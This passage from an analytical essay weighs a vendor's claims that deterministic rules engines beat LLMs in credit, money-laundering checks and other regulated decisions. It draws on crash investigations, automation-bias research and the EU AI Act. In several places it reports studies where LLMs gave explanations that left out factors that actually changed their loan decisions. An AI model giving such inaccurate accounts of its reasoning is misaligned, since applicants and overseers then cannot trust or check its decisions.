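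Duez says that his system reasons causally, and Rainbird promises "causal proof for every decision" on *Noesis*, the page for its graph-drafting software. This is right in one sense, because the income rule did cause the refusal in the loan example. If the applicant earned £25,000 and nothing else changed, the engine would approve the loan. A lender can confirm this by running the case again with that income. An LLM's written reasoning comes with no guarantee that the reasons it gives caused its answer.

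The trace does not show that low incomes cause people to default. To find out whether they do, a lender could approve a random sample of applicants who earn less than £25,000 and compare their repayments with those of people who earn slightly more. Duez's graphs contain only what their makers believe about causes, although he writes that they encode "complex causal relationships".

His promise of complete traceability has a similar limit. The engine's record covers all of the engine's own work, but it cannot show why an LLM read £24,000 as £42,000 or drafted a particular rule. Keeping the source sentence with every rule, as the access control researchers did, at least lets an auditor compare the two.

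### Bias in the rules

Duez also promises to avoid the training-data biases that affect LLMs. An engine whose rules do not mention religion ignores it, which is an advantage over the LLM loan officers that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. The advantage is weaker if an LLM has to judge whether the applicant's employment is stable, because a sentence about religion could influence that judgement.

Rules can also discriminate without any training data. A minimum income requirement excludes many part-time workers, and most part-time workers in Britain are women. A lender that sets the graph's weights from past decisions may carry old prejudices into them. The drafting LLM can also add bias. Where a policy says "stable employment", the LLM might write "permanent contract" because the two often appear together in its training data, and the engine would then reject every freelancer. A reviewer could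 at least find that line and delete it, which nobody can do with a bias in an LLM's weights.

### Money-laundering alerts

Duez's main example in *Automation Bias and the Deterministic Solution* is deciding whether a transaction needs extra money-laundering checks. He says a system is "absolutely reliable in its core reasoning functionality" when the engine alone makes this decision.

Banks already use rules for this, and most of the alerts don't result in a report. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by a US banking trade body, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly four for every 100 alerts. A report is only a suspicion, and at the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4 per cent of them. Napier AI, a vendor of monitoring software, cites a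 US Government Accountability Office report in which one bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and reported nine.

These ratios are only a rough guide to false alarms, because several alerts can lead to one report and banks can miss real crimes. They are consistent with the industry estimate, repeated in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), that more than 95 per cent of rule-based alerts are false.

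Some rule-based systems do much better. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one that looked for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. About 61 per cent of its alerts were genuine, compared with over 89 per cent for a machine-learning system in its first month of live use. The Bank for International Settlements tested other methods in Project Aurora and reported up to 80 per cent fewer false positives than with rules that each bank applied separately. But *Project Aurora Phase 2* shows that the data were synthetic. The project also involved sharing information between institutions, so the gain does not measure the effect of machine learning alone.

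Duez distinguishes his graphs from the "linear" rules of older systems, which he calls brittle. A graph that weighs many signs together may well raise fewer false alarms than a list of thresholds, but he gives no figures. He also promises only that a bank's policy will be applied correctly. An engine could apply the policy correctly every time, with a full trace for each alert, even if 96 of every 100 customers it flagged were innocent.

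## Is he right about human oversight and the EU AI Act?

Many companies that use AI for important decisions rely on an employee to catch its mistakes. In an article for Issue 11 of Data & AI Magazine, Duez calls this the "co-pilot fallacy" and gives three reasons the employee will fail. Automation bias makes reviewers less sceptical the longer a system runs without an obvious error. They cannot check reasoning they cannot see. They also cannot read everything an AI system produces. A firm that drafts tax advice with AI might get dozens of pages for each client, and a misapplied exemption could enter the official record before a reviewer reached it.

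Duez illustrates the problem of hidden reasoning with lawyers who filed court documents containing invented citations. But a lawyer can look up a case in a database without understanding a neural network. These lawyers trusted the text or ran short of time, so they are a better example of deference and overload than of hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle for a loan officer, who cannot look up whether an applicant will repay.

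### The Uber crash

His main example is a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Duez calls the driver's lapse a foreseeable result of how the brain responds to automation that works well for long stretches.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) largely supports what he says about the driver. According to its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she streamed video on her phone for the whole trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also cites research showing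 that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, which supports Duez's claim that oversight gets harder as systems improve.

The car's design contributed too. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if hard braking could no longer prevent a crash.

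Uber had removed other safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash, according to Volvo's simulations. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. After the crash, Uber restored the second crew member and installed cameras that send an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

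The case is therefore good evidence against relying on one person after removing the other protections, but weaker evidence against human oversight in general. A loan officer, for example, has much longer than four seconds to consider a file.

The Uber case also exposes a weakness in Duez's alternative. He writes that a well-designed AI with deterministic oversight won't run a red light, because it cannot break its encoded rules. But Uber's software followed a braking rule that was itself dangerous. Uber's drivers had sometimes met people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the company trained them for it, but it hadn't designed the software to account for such crossings.

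### Is automation bias inevitable?

Duez says that people are "wired to defer" to machines. In the Georgetown University study *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) think this automation bias can be reduced. They argue that it depends on what users know, how engineers design a system and how an organisation trains its staff.

The paper's most useful comparison is between two American missile defence systems with similar levels of automation. The Army ran its Patriot system in automatic mode by default and trained operators with rote drills. In 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq that killed three people. In some of these incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved an attack on a misidentified target.

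The US Navy gave the crews of its Aegis system a larger role in identifying aircraft and warned them that the equipment could fail. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported that it was a military aircraft and was descending.

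Training and procedures can therefore change how much people defer to a machine, although too little trust can be as deadly as too much. The comparison covers only a handful of accidents, so it cannot show which approach is safer overall. Kahn and colleagues also do not measure how much training reduces the bias. Their account of Tesla suggests that warnings alone achieve little. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

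The hardest case for Duez is the UK Post Office's accounting software, which used no AI. Its faults led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Officials trusted the software despite substantial evidence against it, even though that meant believing hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. If people defer this much to conventional software, replacing an LLM with a rules engine will not cure automation bias. A readable record of the engine's reasoning would help only if somebody doubted the result enough to read it.

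### Who notices a wrong rule?

Duez would have people set the rules and then concentrate on edge cases and questions that need judgement, instead of using them as "a desperate last-chance goalie". One advantage is that an expert who corrects a rule also corrects every later decision that uses it.

However, having experts review the rules solves only one of his three problems, hidden reasoning. A busy expert may still defer to the LLM's draft, and there can be too much to read, as with Amazon's 1,467 rules.

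Duez mentions human review and automated tests, but he does not say who would notice a bad rule once it was in use. Suppose a lender's policy is to verify the address of anyone who has moved in the past year, but the rule in the graph is to refuse them. Every refusal would come with a clear explanation that cites the rule. The refusals would not look like edge cases, so they would not reach the staff who handle those.

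The lender could catch such an error by watching for a jump in refusals among particular groups, or by studying complaints. It could also ask staff to decide a random sample of applications without seeing the engine's answers, then investigate the differences. Such checks would be a better form of human oversight than asking somebody to approve each answer.

They would also keep staff in practice. Airbus aircraft have built-in limits that pilots cannot exceed, much like Duez's guardrails. Kahn and colleagues describe the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus, whose crew stalled it after ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot shut off. Afterwards, some people worried that automation had made pilots too dependent on it to cope when it failed. Loan officers who saw only edge cases could similarly lose practice at judging ordinary ones.

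### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. In *What the EU's AI Act Means for Business, Risk and Responsibility*, Duez argues that these requirements favour deterministic systems. The article appeared under his name in Issue 12 of the magazine, but Rainbird's nearly identical repost names McQueen as the author. The table compares the article's main claims with the text of the Act released by the Council of the European Union (2024) and, for Article 14, with the current version in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

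| Duez's claim | What the Act says |
|---|---|
| Most AI in regulated sectors is high-risk | Annex III covers credit scoring, except for fraud detection, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not list money-laundering checks by banks or tax work. |
| Black-box models breach the Act's duties | Articles 12, 13 and 15 require logs, output that users can interpret and appropriate accuracy. They do not rule out any type of model. |
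| The Act requires deterministic, rule-based reasoning | No article requires this. Article 3(1) defines AI broadly enough to include systems that learn. |
| Human oversight is "deeply problematic" | Article 14 names automation bias and still requires human oversight. |
| Fines reach €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of high-risk duties | Article 99 sets these maximums. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies. |

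### Which systems are high-risk?

Duez's list of high-risk uses is too long. Credit scoring and recruitment belong on it, and medical diagnosis can qualify under the Act's separate rules for regulated products. Fraud monitoring does not belong, because the entry on credit in Annex III, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, explicitly excludes it. The next entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for motor or home insurance.

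The European Commission's *Essential Services* excludes two more of his examples. Software that decides whether a health insurance claim is valid is not high-risk under the insurance entry. Software that assesses whether a product suits a customer is not high-risk under the credit entry, unless it also helps to assess creditworthiness.

Duez's main example for his engine is money-laundering checks. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, which summarises the Commission's guidelines, these ordinarily fall outside Annex III unless the same system is also meant to assess creditworthiness. The annex doesn't list tax work either, and under the Act's preamble, tax authorities' administrative systems do not count as law enforcement, which is a high-risk category.

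The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation, and its interpretation is not binding law. But the Act itself contains the exception for fraud and the limits on insurance. Of the four decisions for which Duez finds LLMs unacceptable, Annex III clearly covers loan approvals. It also covers medical eligibility when a public authority decides on care or benefits, but not tax filings or most insurance claims. Other laws still govern those decisions, so a bank cannot ignore explainability just because a system is not high-risk.

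### Does the Act favour rules over LLMs?

Duez says that LLMs cannot provide "the deterministic, rule-based reasoning required by the Act". This is his most serious mistake, because the Act provides for systems that learn from data. Article 10 sets standards for training data, which would be pointless if every system had to run on written rules. Article 15 requires providers to state how accurate their systems are, so it allows for systems that make mistakes.

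An LLM-based system could meet several of the duties. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically, and a lender can record each prompt, answer and model version. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the lender to interpret the output and use it properly, but not a complete account of what happened inside the model.

Duez has a better argument about consistency. Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently, and a lender would struggle to defend an LLM that approved an application on Monday and refused the same one on Tuesday. The Act does not set exact thresholds for accuracy or consistency, and the technical standards meant to clarify this are late.

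His strongest legal argument would be Article 86, which he does not mention. For most kinds of Annex III system, it gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system significantly affects them. A lender, for example, must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A rules engine can supply the exact rule an applicant failed. An LLM can write a plausible explanation, but in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, models often left out factors that had changed their decisions.

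Using a rules engine would not necessarily exempt a lender from the Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from inputs. Recital 12 explains that this excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, but includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. Rainbird advertises that kind of inference, and an LLM drafts many of its rules, so the Act probably covers its software. A lender that used it for credit scoring would then have the same duties as one that used an LLM.

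Duez's plan to keep LLMs at the edges does not avoid these duties either. The Commission exempts some supporting tools in its examples on public benefits, such as software that summarises medical reports for a case handler. One condition is that the case handler reviews the relevant information before deciding. If an LLM passed the facts straight to an engine that made the decision, nobody would do that review.

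### Oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

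The EU therefore recognised Duez's problem and chose a different answer. He lists human oversight among the Act's requirements but never explains how his own system would meet it. Writing good rules in advance is not enough, because the article applies while the system is in use, but it does not require a person to approve every decision. A lender could probably combine his engine with trained staff who monitor results, check samples and can reverse a refusal. The engine's readable record would make their work easier.

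It is doubtful that awareness of automation bias will change how reviewers behave. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can warn loan officers about the bias, but the bank decides how many files they must clear in a day. The Uber investigation supports this criticism, since the company's decisions about staffing and supervision made its driver's inattention more dangerous.

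### The new timetable and the divided market

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

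The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Enforcement of some other parts of the Act, including its rules for general-purpose models, began in August 2026.

Duez writes that the Act "is creating a divide in the market" between vendors who can demonstrate transparency and determinism and those who cannot. He expects vendors who rely only on probabilistic models to struggle in regulated sectors. The duties that are supposed to cause this split are still a year away, so enforcement has not yet tested his forecast.

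Two features of the law could weaken the effect even then. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Also, among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve assessment by an outside body. A company that sells credit-scoring software will assess its own compliance, so an LLM vendor will not need an independent examiner's approval before selling to a bank.

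The lending market is still likely to divide somewhat, because Article 86 will help vendors whose systems can give accurate reasons for a refusal. But determinism alone brings no advantage under the Act. An LLM vendor with good logs, tested accuracy and reliable explanations could stay in the market, and poor documentation could force a rules vendor out. Duez's forecast is also weaker for fraud detection, money-laundering checks and tax, because the high-risk duties mostly do not apply to them.
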